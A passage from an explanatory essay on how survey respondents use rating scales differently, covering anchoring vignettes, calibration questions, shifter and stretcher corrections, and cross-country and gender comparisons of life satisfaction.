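An easier check is whether respondents put the vignettes in the order the researchers intended. In its pilot survey, the Happier Lives Institute compared two sets of three vignettes and gave each set to 64 people. One set, from a 2022 study by Montgomery, included the woman with back pain. The institute wrote the other set, which focused on the characters' states of mind. One character in that set, Christina, is generally happy but finds her well-paid work meaningless, rarely sees her close friends and has headaches twice a week.

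Of the 64 people who rated Montgomery's characters, 50 (78%) put them in the intended order, and 12 of the other 14 rated the middle character below the one meant to be lowest. All 64 people who rated the institute's characters put them in the intended order. The institute takes this as a tentative sign that people interpreted its vignettes more similarly than Montgomery's.

That may be so, but part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The average ratings of the institute's three characters were further apart, so respondents were less likely to put them in the wrong order. Describing a character's state of mind also gives respondents part of the answer. People can differ about how satisfied a "generally happy" person is, or about what a 7 means, and still agree that she is doing better than someone who is miserable. Agreement on the order is therefore not enough for vignette equivalence,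 which also requires people to see the same level of satisfaction in a given character.

### Circles, curves and imaginary continents

People may imagine different lives when they read the same vignette. One solution is to ask about something they can see instead. Benjamin and colleagues call any question with the same true answer for everyone a *calibration question*. Vignettes are calibration questions if vignette equivalence holds. Another example is "How dark is this circle?", asked about a picture of a gray circle and answered on a scale from 0 to 100. Screens and eyesight vary, but a person's marriage or income doesn't affect how dark the circle is.

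Researchers on "response styles" in psychology and marketing had long tried to correct for people's general habits in using numbers. The simplest method is to rescale each person's answers so that everyone has the same average and spread. But this makes a cheerful person and a miserable person look alike, since it treats their real differences as habits. A calibration question avoids this problem because its right answer is the same for everyone.

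Benjamin and colleagues put 18 calibration questions to Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Nine were visual and asked people to rate how dark circles were, how curvy lines were, and how large a region of a fictional continent was. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information, and crime and violence where one lives. The questions came in sets of three, with a low, a middle and a high level. The survey also asked 33 questions about respondents' own well-being, all on a slider from 0, the "lowest level possible," to 100, the "highest level possible." Of the 5,970 people who finished, 3,358 passed the quality checks. They were younger and better educated than Americans in general.

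People put Benjamin and colleagues' sets in the right order in 68% of cases, compared with one in six by guessing. In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, which used its own pictures of circles, angles and partly filled squares, between 94% and 98% of people got the order right. Benjamin and colleagues avoided extreme levels to keep ratings from clustering at the ends of the scale, which probably made their sets harder to sort.

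### The shifter and the stretcher

Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's scale use with two numbers. The *shifter* moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the *stretcher* spreads them out or squeezes them together:

answer = shifter + stretcher × level

The level is the rating the average respondent would give the same state. It replaces the imaginary master scale, so a corrected score of 80 describes a life that respondents would rate 80 on average.

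Suppose Hana has a shifter of 30 and a stretcher of 0.5, while Leo has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1. This is how they would rate the same states:

| Level on the common scale | Hana's answer | Leo's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 70 | 80 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 |

Hana rates her life 70 and Leo rates his 75, but Hana is doing better on the common scale. She squeezes her answers into the range from 30 to 80, so her 70 corresponds to (70 − 30) / 0.5 = 80, while Leo's 75 corresponds to 75. Omar, whose personal range covers only half of the master scale, stretches his answers instead. On a scale from 0 to 100, he has a shifter of −40 and a stretcher of 2.

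To estimate the two numbers, the researchers take the average answer to each calibration question as its level, then fit a straight line through each person's answers against those levels. Suppose three circles get average ratings of 20, 50 and 80, and Hana rates them 40, 55 and 70. The line through her answers starts at 30 and has a slope of 0.5.

The correction requires people's scales to be straight-line transformations of one another. When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one demographic group's average answers against another's, the points lay close to a line. The correction also requires a broad version of response consistency, in which people, on average, use the scale the same way to rate circles and vignettes as they do to answer questions about their lives.

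Hana and Leo agree at 60. In the survey, too, differences in spread pivot around a level of about 60, so Benjamin and colleagues report a person's shift at that point instead of at 0. By that measure Hana has a squeeze but no shift. People's shifts at the pivot have a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95% of stretchers lie between about 0.4 and 1.6. Hana's stretcher is near the low end of that range, but many people are like her.

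### How far do habits carry over?

A person's habits in rating circles are only useful if the same habits affect their answers about their life. People who gave higher ratings on the visual questions reported higher well-being on average, but the correlation was only 0.12. The spread of their visual ratings and the spread of their well-being ratings also had a correlation of 0.12. Vignette ratings correlated much more strongly with well-being ratings, at 0.39 for the averages and 0.46 for the spread.

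That gap may arise because people have particular habits for rating lives, which vignettes capture and circles don't. Or people with good lives may imagine the characters' lives as good too, which would raise the correlation even if everyone used the scale identically. This second explanation seems to fit the correlation of 0.39 better than the one of 0.46, since a happy person's tendency to see others as happy has no obvious connection with how widely their answers spread. But the data don't show which explanation is right, and real differences in well-being weaken all four correlations.

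To measure how general these habits are, Benjamin and colleagues gave 701 people a longer survey, with 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. For each topic, they worked out how each person would rate something at a fixed level, such as 70, and tested how well the person's habits on the other topics predicted that rating. After removing random error, the other topics explained 56% of the differences between people at a level of 70 and 60% at a level of 54. About three-fifths of the differences in scale use are therefore general, and the rest are specific to a topic. The share rose to about 76% when they left out the visual questions and vignettes about matters such as government corruption. Again, either people use similar scales for similar topics, or they imagine the same life when filling in the details of every vignette.

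The habits are also fairly stable. When people answered the same questions again, typically seven weeks later, 89% of the variation in stretchers persisted, but only 55% of the variation in shifters did, so someone who rates everything high today may not do so in two months.

Correcting for general habits therefore cannot remove the topic-specific two-fifths. Using only vignettes about life satisfaction would in principle remove both the general and the topic-specific parts, but only if people understand those vignettes the same way.

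### Correcting one person and correcting a group

Benjamin and colleagues advise against using Hana's shifter and stretcher to correct her score, because the correction divides by the stretcher, which a short list of questions measures poorly.

Even with 18 questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27. Hana's true stretcher is 0.5 and her answers pivot at 60, so her corrected score is 60 + (70 − 60) / 0.5 = 80. If her stretcher is overestimated by 0.27, the corrected score is 60 + 10 / 0.77 = 73. If it is underestimated by 0.27, the score is 60 + 10 / 0.23 = 103, which is above the top of the scale. The correction is therefore noisy. It is also biased, since those two scores average 88, not 80, because underestimating the stretcher changes the score more than overestimating it by the same amount. With three questions, the typical error would be about two and a half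 times as large, and some people's estimated stretchers would be close to zero or even negative.

So the calibration questions can show that Leo's 75 might be worth less than Hana's 70, but a few of them aren't enough to show whether it is. The C score, which places each person among the vignettes, calls for similar caution because it also relies on a few error-prone ratings, even though it involves no division.

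Comparing groups is easier, because a researcher can avoid the division. Suppose the average level of life satisfaction is 67. The researcher uses each person's line to work out what they would answer if their life were at that level. For Hana, this *benchmark* is 30 + 0.5 × 67 = 63.5. If the estimate of her stretcher is wrong by 0.27 in either direction, the benchmark moves up or down by about 1.9 points around the pivot, and over thousands of people these errors cancel. Since everyone's benchmark refers to the same life, any difference between two groups' average benchmarks must come from scale use. The researcher subtracts that difference from the difference between the groups' average answers.

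On one question, after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, married people answer 4.7 points higher than unmarried people and their benchmark is 1.6 points higher, so the corrected difference is 3.1 points. This method removes differences in shift between the groups but still gives people with large stretchers more weight. Benjamin and colleagues checked it against a second method that doesn't give them more weight. They compared the two methods' results for 33 well-being questions and 29 characteristics, and found a detectable difference in only nine of the comparisons.

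### What the correction changes

The correction changed little for life satisfaction. Unemployment was associated with a score 8.3 points lower before the correction and 9.2 points lower after it. The association with income stayed at 5.1 points for each unit of log income, or about a 2.7-fold increase in income. The correction mattered more for a question about not feeling anxious. The association with being married fell by a third, from 4.7 to 3.1 points. The association with attending religious services fell by half, from 1.8 to 0.9 points for each step on a six-step scale from never to more than once a week.

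Benjamin and colleagues trace the difference to the level at which people typically answer each question. For example, each step in religious attendance goes with answers that are 0.66 points higher at the pivot of 60 and a stretcher that is 0.04 lower, which pulls answers toward 60. Life satisfaction averages 67, so the lower stretcher offsets part of the shift, leaving 0.66 − 0.04 × 7, or about 0.4 points. Not feeling anxious averages 54, so the lower stretcher adds to the shift, making 0.66 + 0.04 × 6, or 0.9 points. The same habits can therefore distort answers to one question and barely affect answers to another in the same survey.

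Age, income, religion and all the other demographic characteristics together explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% of the variation in stretchers. CHOPIT relies on such characteristics, so it would miss most of the differences in how individuals use the scale.

The correction had its largest effect on inequality of well-being. The variance of life satisfaction fell from 662 to 274, and that of the three other main questions also fell by more than half. About four-fifths of the reduction comes from removing random error in people's answers, and only one-fifth from correcting for differences in how they use scales. For life satisfaction, scale use accounts for only about 12% of the original variance. The researchers had no direct measure of the error in the well-being answers and assumed that it was the same as in the calibration questions. When they instead estimated it from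 the differences between people's answers to the same well-being questions on two occasions, the reduction was only about half as large.

To check the whole approach, they asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and also to give it in feet and inches. Before the correction, a one-standard-deviation difference in actual height went with a difference of 0.49 standard deviations in the rating. After it, the figure was 0.85. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Similar comparisons for air quality, crime and family finances also improved. This is encouraging, but the gain is partly due to how the corrected figure is calculated. The researchers divide by a standard deviation from which they have removed random error, and this smaller number raises the result even if the scale-use correction does nothing. In the well-being questions, the raw standard deviations were too large by a factor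 of roughly 1.5. That factor alone would raise the figure for height from 0.49 to about 0.74.

### A larger sample and two reviews

Benjamin and colleagues presented a revised version at the March 2026 workshop, with three life-satisfaction vignettes, three visual questions and about 10,000 respondents from the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel. Correcting life satisfaction with the vignettes raised the figure for log income from 3.65 to 5.93 and moved the figure for unemployment from −5.83 to −7.21, but hardly changed the figure for marriage. The link between subjective and actual height rose from 0.49 to 0.60, and the link for weight rose from 0.23 to 0.51, both smaller gains than in the first sample.

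The new result for income is much larger than anything in the 2023 paper's life-satisfaction results, and Deaton's objection applies to it directly. The correction raises the figure for income because richer people gave the characters lower ratings. They may be stricter raters, in which case the correction is right. But they may also find it harder to imagine enjoying a modest life and rate it lower because they see it as a worse life, in which case the vignettes have introduced an error. Repeating the comparison with only the circles would help, since each circle is equally dark for rich and poor raters, although this would miss any habits specific to rating lives.

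Economists use such figures to calculate how much extra income would make up for things like unemployment. According to The Unjournal's summary, Ori Heffetz, one of Benjamin's co-authors, said that the correction could change this amount by a factor of five. Another, Miles Kimball, said the corrected amount was five times as large. The coefficients presented later the same day imply a smaller change in the other direction. With them, making up for unemployment takes 5.83 / 3.65 = 1.6 units of log income before the correction and 7.21 / 5.93 = 1.2 after it. This means a person's income would have to rise to about 4.9 times its original level without the correction, and 3.4 times with it.

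The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had published two reviews of the earlier version in *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025). Both reviewers gave it 95 out of 100. Caspar Kaiser, who worked on the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, saw a trade-off in the choice of questions. Everyone probably sees the same circle, but people may not rate circles on the same scale as their own life. They probably do use the same scale for life-satisfaction vignettes, but may not understand the vignettes in the same way. He doubted that any single question could meet both requirements, and he wanted a direct comparison with the type of model that CHOPIT belongs to. He thought the most important result was how little the correction changed the figures for life satisfaction. If it held up, this result would reassure researchers who had never corrected for scale use, but the new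 income figure makes it less secure.

Kaiser also wanted the method tried in other countries and in established household surveys. In his workshop slides, *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2026), he proposed testing whether people perceive the calibration questions alike by repeating the analysis with different subsets of the questions and seeing whether the results change.

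Alberto Prati, the other reviewer, was more worried about survey space. He was unsure how well the correction works with the two or three calibration questions that a real survey has room for, and even two are a burden when space is tight. He suspects this is one reason few large surveys have adopted vignettes in 20 years. Estimating both a shifter and a stretcher takes at least two calibration questions per person. In the researchers' simulations, the group estimates performed well with three or more.

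Surveys without room for calibration questions might borrow a correction from another survey. Benjamin and colleagues suggest putting the questions into one large national survey, measuring how the benchmark varies with age, income and other characteristics, and using the results to adjust other surveys that recorded the same characteristics. The borrowed figures would have to come from people who use scales the same way as those in the survey being adjusted, and from a question with a similar average answer. For instance, a correction for life satisfaction in the United States would be wrong for anxiety there, and might be wrong for life satisfaction in Mexico.

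## Comparing countries and groups

In a Eurobarometer survey, 64% of Danes but only 16% of the French said they were very satisfied with their lives. Denmark and France have similar incomes, schooling and life expectancy, so the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested in 2004 that the two peoples might have different norms for describing themselves. Vignettes let researchers estimate how much of such a gap remains once everyone's answers are on the same scale.

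### Danes and Italians

*Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues, 2011) used answers from 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. Respondents rated their own life satisfaction in five categories, from very dissatisfied to very satisfied, and then rated the life satisfaction of two fictional characters. John is 63, lost his wife two years ago and has just had to stop working because of heart problems. Carry is a 72-year-old widow with arthritis who owns her house, plays bridge twice a week and goes on vacation with friends.

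More than 90% of Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their own lives, compared with slightly over 60% of Italians. But the Danes also rated the vignette characters generously. Nearly 80% of Danes thought Carry was satisfied or very satisfied, compared with fewer than 40% of the French.

The researchers estimated the gaps between countries with an ordinary ordered probit and then with the CHOPIT model, which lets thresholds differ between people. Both models control for age, health, wealth, income and family situation. The table shows each country's difference from Germany, in standard deviations of the random error.

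| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Sweden | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Netherlands | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Belgium | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Poland | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| France | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| Czech Republic | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Italy | −0.46 | −0.08 |

The gap between Denmark and Italy fell from 1.08 to 0.13, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. It shrank because the estimated thresholds differ between countries. A typical Dane starts choosing "satisfied" at a level of −1.00, a typical Italian at −0.27, and a typical French person at −0.07. At a level of −0.5, the Dane would answer "satisfied" and the other two "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied".

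European countries still differ in satisfaction after the correction, which mostly changed their order. The gap between the top and bottom countries shrank only from 1.08 to 0.91, because the Netherlands replaced Denmark at the top and the Czech Republic replaced Italy at the bottom. The gap between the Netherlands and the Czech Republic more than doubled, from 0.37 to 0.91.

The corrected ranking isn't precise either. Denmark's level is statistically indistinguishable from those of Spain, Germany, Belgium, Poland and Italy, and the top three countries are indistinguishable from one another.

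Angelini and colleagues found it reassuring that the corrected ranking of countries was closer to their ranking on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The rank correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.90. But eight of the ten countries have nearly the same index, between 0.940 and 0.958, so their ranking on it depends on tiny differences. The index also doesn't measure satisfaction.

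Their tests of the vignettes are more informative. In every country, at least 88% of respondents' answers were consistent with Carry being more satisfied than John. When the researchers ran the model separately for Protestant, Catholic and formerly communist countries, the estimated distance between John and Carry was 1.02, 1.10 and 1.12, respectively. Similar distances are consistent with vignette equivalence but don't prove it.

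To test response consistency, the researchers looked at people whose lives resembled John's. As they narrowed the sample to widowed men of about his age, with grandchildren and no job, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and of John rose from 0.09 to 0.80. This is encouraging, but the final group was very small. A high correlation also doesn't show that people rated themselves and John the same, because the correlation would be perfect even if everyone rated himself one category above John.

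### The Dutch and the Americans

The size of a correction can depend heavily on what the vignettes are about. In *Vignettes and Self-Reports of Work Disability in the United States and the Netherlands*, Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2007) studied whether people reported a health problem that limited the paid work they could do. Among people aged 45 to 54, 36.8% of the Dutch and 17.6% of Americans said yes, yet Americans of that age were about twice as likely to have diabetes and much more likely to have arthritis.

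The researchers wrote 15 vignettes, five each about pain, emotional problems and heart disease. One character, Katie, occasionally has back pain at work, but hasn't had any for several months. The Dutch were more likely than Americans to see mild problems like these as a limitation. For the mildest pain vignette, 38% of Americans said the person was not limited at all, compared with 25% of the Dutch.

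The table shows the share of Dutch people aged 51 to 64 who would report a work disability if they used the American scale. The American rate is about 23% throughout.

| Vignettes used | Dutch rate on the American scale | Gap with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 13.1 points |
| All 15 | 28.3% | 5.5 points |
| Emotional problems only | 24.3% | 1.5 points |
| Pain only | 28.2% | 5.4 points |
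| Heart disease only | 32.9% | 10.1 points |

With all the vignettes, differences in scale use explain more than half of the gap. With only the emotional ones they explain almost all of it, and with only the heart ones less than a quarter. This is probably because doctors can measure heart disease, while people have to decide for themselves how much sadness or pain counts as a limitation. The researchers also tried a more flexible model with a separate scale for each kind of problem, and the gap was 5.4 points, close to the main result. That supports the conclusion that about half of the gap comes from scale use, although the estimate depends heavily on which vignettes are used.

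In *International Comparisons of Work Disability*, Banks, Kapteyn and colleagues added the United Kingdom to the comparison and found that disability rates also depended on the question's wording, although large gaps between countries remained when the wording was identical.

Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest, in *Life Satisfaction*, found similar differences in how people rate their lives overall. Americans chose the ends of the scale more often than the Dutch, who tended to stay in the middle. *Are Americans Really Less Happy With Their Incomes?* (2011), by the same researchers, covers satisfaction with income alone. Americans seemed clearly less satisfied with their incomes than the Dutch, but after the correction the distribution of satisfaction was essentially the same in both countries.

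### Judging oneself against the neighbors

People in different countries use scales differently partly because they compare themselves with those around them. A student who does an hour of homework a night may call herself hardworking if her classmates do half an hour, but not if they do three hours. Psychologists call this the *reference-group effect*. It tends to hide differences between countries, because students measure themselves against their own country's average.

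In 2002, Steven Heine and his colleagues described how self-ratings can hide differences between countries. Experts on East Asia and North America agreed that East Asians were more collectivistic, meaning that they put more weight on the group than on the individual. But when people in the two regions rated themselves on questionnaires, the expected difference didn't appear. A Japanese or Canadian student who judges how much she defers to her group compares herself with other students from her own country.

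When Heine and his colleagues then varied whom people compared themselves with, more of the expected difference appeared. They also found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds in the same country than between people in different countries. This makes sense if people in the same country share a reference group, so their answers reflect how they really differ.

People may also differ in which point on the scale they consider ideal. In a 2018 study of more than two dozen countries, the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues asked people how much happiness, health, freedom and other good things they would ideally have. People from cultures that emphasize context, change and contradiction, many of them in East Asia, chose more moderate levels for themselves than people from other cultures. A Japanese respondent who answers 7 and would ideally be at 7 or 8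 may therefore be as close to the life she wants as an American who answers 9.

This could make a country's average ladder score a poor guide to how far its people are from the lives they want. The score could still be a good guide to how good their lives are, since someone who wants only moderate happiness can be less happy than someone else. Most of Nilsson's British respondents also preferred a step below 10, so the preference for moderation isn't limited to other countries.

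### Support from teachers in 64 countries and regions

The reference-group effect may explain a puzzle in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Within a country, students who say they are motivated in math tend to do better at it, but countries where students report more motivation tend to do worse. In a trial for the 2012 test, Patrick Kyllonen and Jonas Bertling used vignettes to rescore the motivation answers, and the correlation across countries became positive too.

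He, Buchholz and Klieme (2017), in *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports*, analyzed the main 2012 survey, with 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. The students read about three math teachers. The first set homework every other day and always returned the answers before examinations, the second set it once a week and also returned the answers, and the third set it once a week and never returned them. Students said how much they agreed that each teacher was concerned about students' learning, then rated their own teacher's support with statements such as "The teacher helps students with their learning." A second set of vignettes and statements covered how well teachers controlled the classroom.

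The researchers replaced each rating with its place among the same student's vignette ratings, the C score that King and colleagues developed. Before rescoring, students who reported more support did very slightly worse in math (standardized coefficient −0.02). After rescoring, students with higher support scores did better (0.10). The coefficient for classroom control rose from 0.05 to 0.11 with two vignettes and to 0.18 with three. Links between the questionnaire scales weakened, and the strongest fell from 0.38 to about 0.17, presumably because students' general habits of agreeing or disagreeing had inflated the original links.

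A successful correction would produce these changes, since supportive teachers and orderly classrooms should help students learn. But the changes could also have other causes.

About a quarter of the students, from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania, gave inconsistent rankings of how supportive the three vignette teachers were. These students averaged 454 in math, while the others averaged 481. When a student's answers allowed several scores, the researchers used the highest for this part of the analysis, which on this scale meant the least support. Students with inconsistent rankings, who tended to be weaker at math, therefore often got the least supportive score their answers allowed. That alone could create a positive link between support and achievement, and the researchers didn't report the link under the opposite rule.

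The correction may also misinterpret harsh ratings. In countries with higher math scores, students rated the least supportive teacher in the vignettes more harshly (the correlation across countries was 0.65). The correction treats this as a stricter standard and raises these students' ratings of their own teachers. That is right if they expect more of teachers, as the researchers believe. But stronger students may also have read the descriptions more carefully and noticed that the least supportive teacher never returned the homework.

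He and colleagues raise other doubts themselves. Their vignettes about support describe homework, which the statements about students' own teachers don't mention. The vignette about the least orderly class says that the teacher arrives late "as a result" of the students' interruptions, which is a strange explanation. The researchers also didn't test response consistency or vignette equivalence in the PISA data.

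The rankings depended on whether the researchers rescored the ratings and how many vignettes they used. Before rescoring, the five places ranked highest for teacher support were Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and Indonesia. Afterward they were Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and either Taiwan or Kazakhstan, depending on the number of vignettes. For classroom control, Hong Kong and Singapore were in the top five when the researchers used two vignettes. When they added the third, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia were in the top five instead.

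### Women and men

Women in many countries report slightly higher life satisfaction than men, though on average they earn less and report worse health. Montgomery (2022), in *Reversing the gender gap in happiness*, tested whether women and men use the scale differently, with data from the Gallup World Poll in 102 countries. Respondents placed themselves and then six characters on the Cantril ladder (Gallup, *Research Demystifies the Gender Gap in Life Satisfaction*). Women rated every character higher than men did, whether the character was male or female. When Montgomery simulated women's answers on men's scale, their average fell below men's.

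The reversal is small. In a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Montgomery put the corrected gap at about −0.015 and described it as a reversal of about 150%, which implies women were ahead by about 0.03 before correction. The result also depends on the assumption that women rate the characters higher only because they are more generous with numbers. If they are more hopeful about how other people cope with back pain or divorce, the correction goes too far. The ladder's "for you" wording may also have weakened response consistency.

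Other studies don't find the same reversal. In the European data of Angelini and colleagues, women were ahead of men by 0.16 before the correction and by 0.13 after it. The samples differ, since those respondents were all 50 or older and lived in ten European countries. Sex differences in scale use may also vary between countries. In the work disability study, Kapteyn and colleagues found that American women needed a more serious problem than American men before they reported a limitation, but found no such difference in the Netherlands.

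Kaiser, Muggleton and colleagues reviewed this literature in *Two paradoxes in women's well-being* (2025) and found no consensus on how much of the gap comes from scale use. Women's advantage in life satisfaction is larger in the Middle East, North Africa and East Asia, and smaller or sometimes reversed in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and formerly communist countries. The direction of the gap also changes with the time of year. A meta-analysis of 281 results, some from unrepresentative samples, found no advantage for women.

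Women and men may also have different things in mind when they answer. In a study the review describes, women gave more weight to financial security, family and health, and thought more about the present. Men gave more weight to work, status and hobbies, and thought more about their whole lives. A vignette correction wouldn't remove that difference, because it depends on both sexes judging the same thing.

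The evidence that women have worse mental health is much more consistent. They report more depression, anxiety and pain than men in most parts of the world. In *The gender wellbeing gap* (2024), Blanchflower and Bryson estimated the gap on 50 measures and also found consistent gaps in mental health but contradictory ones in happiness and satisfaction. One life-satisfaction question is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether men or women are doing better.

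### The case for a shared standard

Some economists think that ladder answers are comparable around the world despite these problems. In 2008, Angus Deaton, who later criticized vignettes, looked at Gallup's first worldwide results and found that average ladder answers rose steadily with national income, among rich countries as well as poor ones. He concluded that people seem to use a global standard for the best and worst possible lives, since Danes know how hard life is in Togo and the Togolese know from television and newspapers how good life is in Denmark.

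Average ratings differ greatly between rich and poor countries, which is strong evidence against the idea that everyone judges their life only by local standards. If each country's endpoints moved fully with its living conditions, all countries would have about the same average.

His evidence is also compatible with partly local standards, though. Suppose people in a rich country stand at 80 on the master scale and people in a poor country at 30. If both have ladders that run from 0 to 100, they answer 8 and 3. But perhaps people in the rich country can't imagine falling below 20, and people in the poor country can't imagine rising above 80. Then the rich country's ladder runs from 20 to 100 and the poor country's from 0 to 80, so their average answers are 7.5 (60 / 80 of the way up) and 3.75 (30 / 80). The gap falls from 5 steps to 3.75. If so, the ladder understates the difference between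 rich and poor countries.

John Helliwell, Christopher Barrington-Leigh and their colleagues offered a second argument in 2010. They used Gallup data to estimate how life evaluations depend on things like income, having someone to count on and freedom to choose what to do with one's life. The results were similar in different parts of the world. They concluded that countries' averages differ because their circumstances differ, not because people have different ideas of a good life.

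Similar predictors are good evidence that people care about similar things and spread their answers about equally widely, but they are little help in telling whether one country shifts all its answers up. If every Dane added a step to their answer, the gap between richer and poorer Danes would stay the same. The predictors also aren't identical everywhere. Income was the least important of four areas of life for both the Dutch and the Americans, but Kapteyn and colleagues found that life satisfaction varied substantially more with income in the United States.

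People in rich and poor countries can share a standard for judging lives even if countries that are about equally rich differ in how they use the rating scale. The French may know as well as the Danes what poverty in Togo is like and still be more reluctant to call a pleasant life with arthritis satisfying.

### Testing whether questions work alike

*Measurement invariance* means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers test it on scales with several questions by comparing how the answers are related in each group. The weakest level requires that the same questions reflect the same trait in every group. The next, metric invariance, also requires that each question be as closely tied to the trait in one group as in another, which lets researchers compare relationships, such as the link between satisfaction and income. Scalar invariance also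 requires that equally satisfied people from different groups give the same average answer to each question. Researchers usually want at least partial scalar invariance before they compare group averages.

Swami, Stieger and colleagues, in *Life satisfaction around the world* (2025), ran these tests on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which has five statements such as "I am satisfied with my life." They used answers collected between 2020 and 2022 from 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. The five statements formed a single scale in every group, and each was related to the underlying trait about as strongly across groups. But full scalar invariance held for only seven of the 72 national groups (some nations were surveyed in several languages and so had more than one group). The researchers reached partial invariance after they dropped three groups and required only two of the five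 statements to work alike.

The statement "The conditions of my life are excellent" caused the most trouble, perhaps because people in some countries think a life can be satisfying without being excellent. Language matters even within a country, since the different language versions of the survey failed the test of full scalar invariance in all six nations that had more than one.

In the resulting comparison, French-speaking Canada, Israel, and Bosnia and Herzegovina were more than a standard deviation above the United Kingdom, which was near the bottom, just above Taiwan, Japan and Ukraine. This is hard to believe as a ranking of nations, since the United Kingdom scores much higher than Bosnia on Gallup's ladder. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the result. Most participants answered online during the pandemic, and each national team recruited its own. All 360 participants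 in Japan were women, while the English-language sample in the Philippines included no women. The average age was 20 in Indonesia and 55 among those who answered in Icelandic.

Comparisons between men and women, and between age groups, passed the test of full scalar invariance. Women and men differed by 0.004 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

Failing the test is a reason to distrust a comparison, but passing it doesn't prove that averages are comparable. If people in one country added a point to all five answers, the answers would still fit together in the same way, and the test would treat the extra point as higher satisfaction. Using PISA data, He and colleagues rescored students' ratings of teacher support with the vignettes about classroom control, and ratings of classroom control with the vignettes about teacher support. Both scales passed the test of scalar invariance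 with the wrong vignettes, but the resulting scores correlated only 0.44 to 0.48 with scores from the matching ones.

### Which gaps to believe

In the European data, the threshold between "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" and "satisfied" was 0.93 lower in Denmark than in France, a difference nearly as large as the widest gap between any two of the ten countries before correction. Differences in scale use could therefore produce almost any gap that a survey finds between countries with similar living conditions. On a ladder where a country's answers have a standard deviation of 2, a difference of 0.93 would be nearly two steps. The estimate is rough because it relies on two vignettes, but it gives good reason to ignore differences of a few tenths of a step between countries near the top of a happiness ranking.

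The gaps between the richest and poorest countries are more believable. They are much wider, they match large differences in income and health, and local standards would tend to narrow them. Vignettes have not shown that people in a country with very poor living conditions are really as satisfied as Danes. But the exact size of the gaps is uncertain, because nobody has measured how much the scale's endpoints differ between countries like Denmark and Zimbabwe.

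The direction of the main influences on life satisfaction also seems reliable. In the European data, the correction raised the advantage of having a partner from 0.31 to 0.37, left the effect of having been diagnosed with depression or a similar disorder at −0.32, and changed the effect of being unemployed, disabled or a homemaker, compared with having a job, from −0.26 to −0.40. In the 65-nation study, people who felt financially secure were more satisfied both within and between nations, and people with partners were more satisfied than those without. The two sets of results come from different questions and samples, but they are associations, which don't show what would happen if someone's circumstances changed.

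Correcting for differences in how groups use a scale can widen the measured gap between them. Americans with little schooling report more work disability than highly educated ones, but Kapteyn and colleagues found that the less educated group also needs a more severe limitation before calling themselves disabled. Correcting for this widened the gap between the two groups by about a quarter.

Small gaps, such as the one between women and men, need the most caution. The sign of that gap depends on the sample, the question and the correction, so policy shouldn't be based on it. When the result matters, researchers should estimate the gap with several sets of vignettes and publish all the estimates. They should also group countries into broad bands unless the order stays the same under every reasonable correction. If a country falls from 1st to 5th because a vignette about a widow with arthritis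 is replaced with one about a divorced man with a good job, the fall doesn't reflect a change in the country, and its government doesn't need to explain it.

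## Asking again later: when the endpoints move

Researchers also compare countries with their own past. In surveys from 1959 to 2005, Americans' average answer on the Cantril ladder was nearly always between 6.4 and 7, although income per person more than doubled. Yet at any given time, richer Americans give higher answers, and richer countries have higher averages. Economists call this combination the Easterlin paradox.

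Moving endpoints could explain why the average answer stays flat while people become better off. Omar's answer fell even though his life improved, because the top of his ladder rose faster. If the top rises only as fast as people's lives improve, the average answer stays the same.

*Rescaling* is a change over time in what a person means by the points of the scale, including its ends. The ladder can stretch, as Omar's did, when the top rises and the bottom stays put. It can also shift, when both ends rise or fall by the same amount.

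### Combining present and remembered ratings

Answers about the present alone can't reveal rescaling, but Cantril also asked people where they had stood five years earlier. In 1964, Americans rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92 on average, whereas in 1959 Americans had rated their lives at 6.58. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, treat such gaps as a sign that the ladder has changed, because people rate the past on their current ladder.

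Their model has two equations. LSₜ is the rating people give their present life in year t, and hₜ is how well their life is really going, in steps of the first year's ladder. The bottom of the year-t ladder lies at kₜ on the first ladder, and dₜ is its width relative to the first:

LSₜ = (hₜ − kₜ) / dₜ

These numbers play the same role over time as Benjamin and colleagues' shifter and stretcher play between people, except that a larger d squeezes answers together. The remembered rating, RLSₜ, puts the earlier life on the present ladder, less an average memory error m:

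RLSₜ = (hₜ₋₁ − kₜ) / dₜ − m

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes k, because both ratings use the same ladder:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + dₜ × (LSₜ − RLSₜ − m)

That still leaves d unknown, so Prati and Senik work out two cases. If the ladder only shifts, d is 1. If it only stretches, k is 0. The equations then become:

- Shift only: hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + (LSₜ − RLSₜ − m)
- Stretch only: hₜ = hₜ₋₁ × LSₜ / (RLSₜ + m)

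(One formula in the paper's main text adds the memory term in the first case, but the published results come from subtracting it.)

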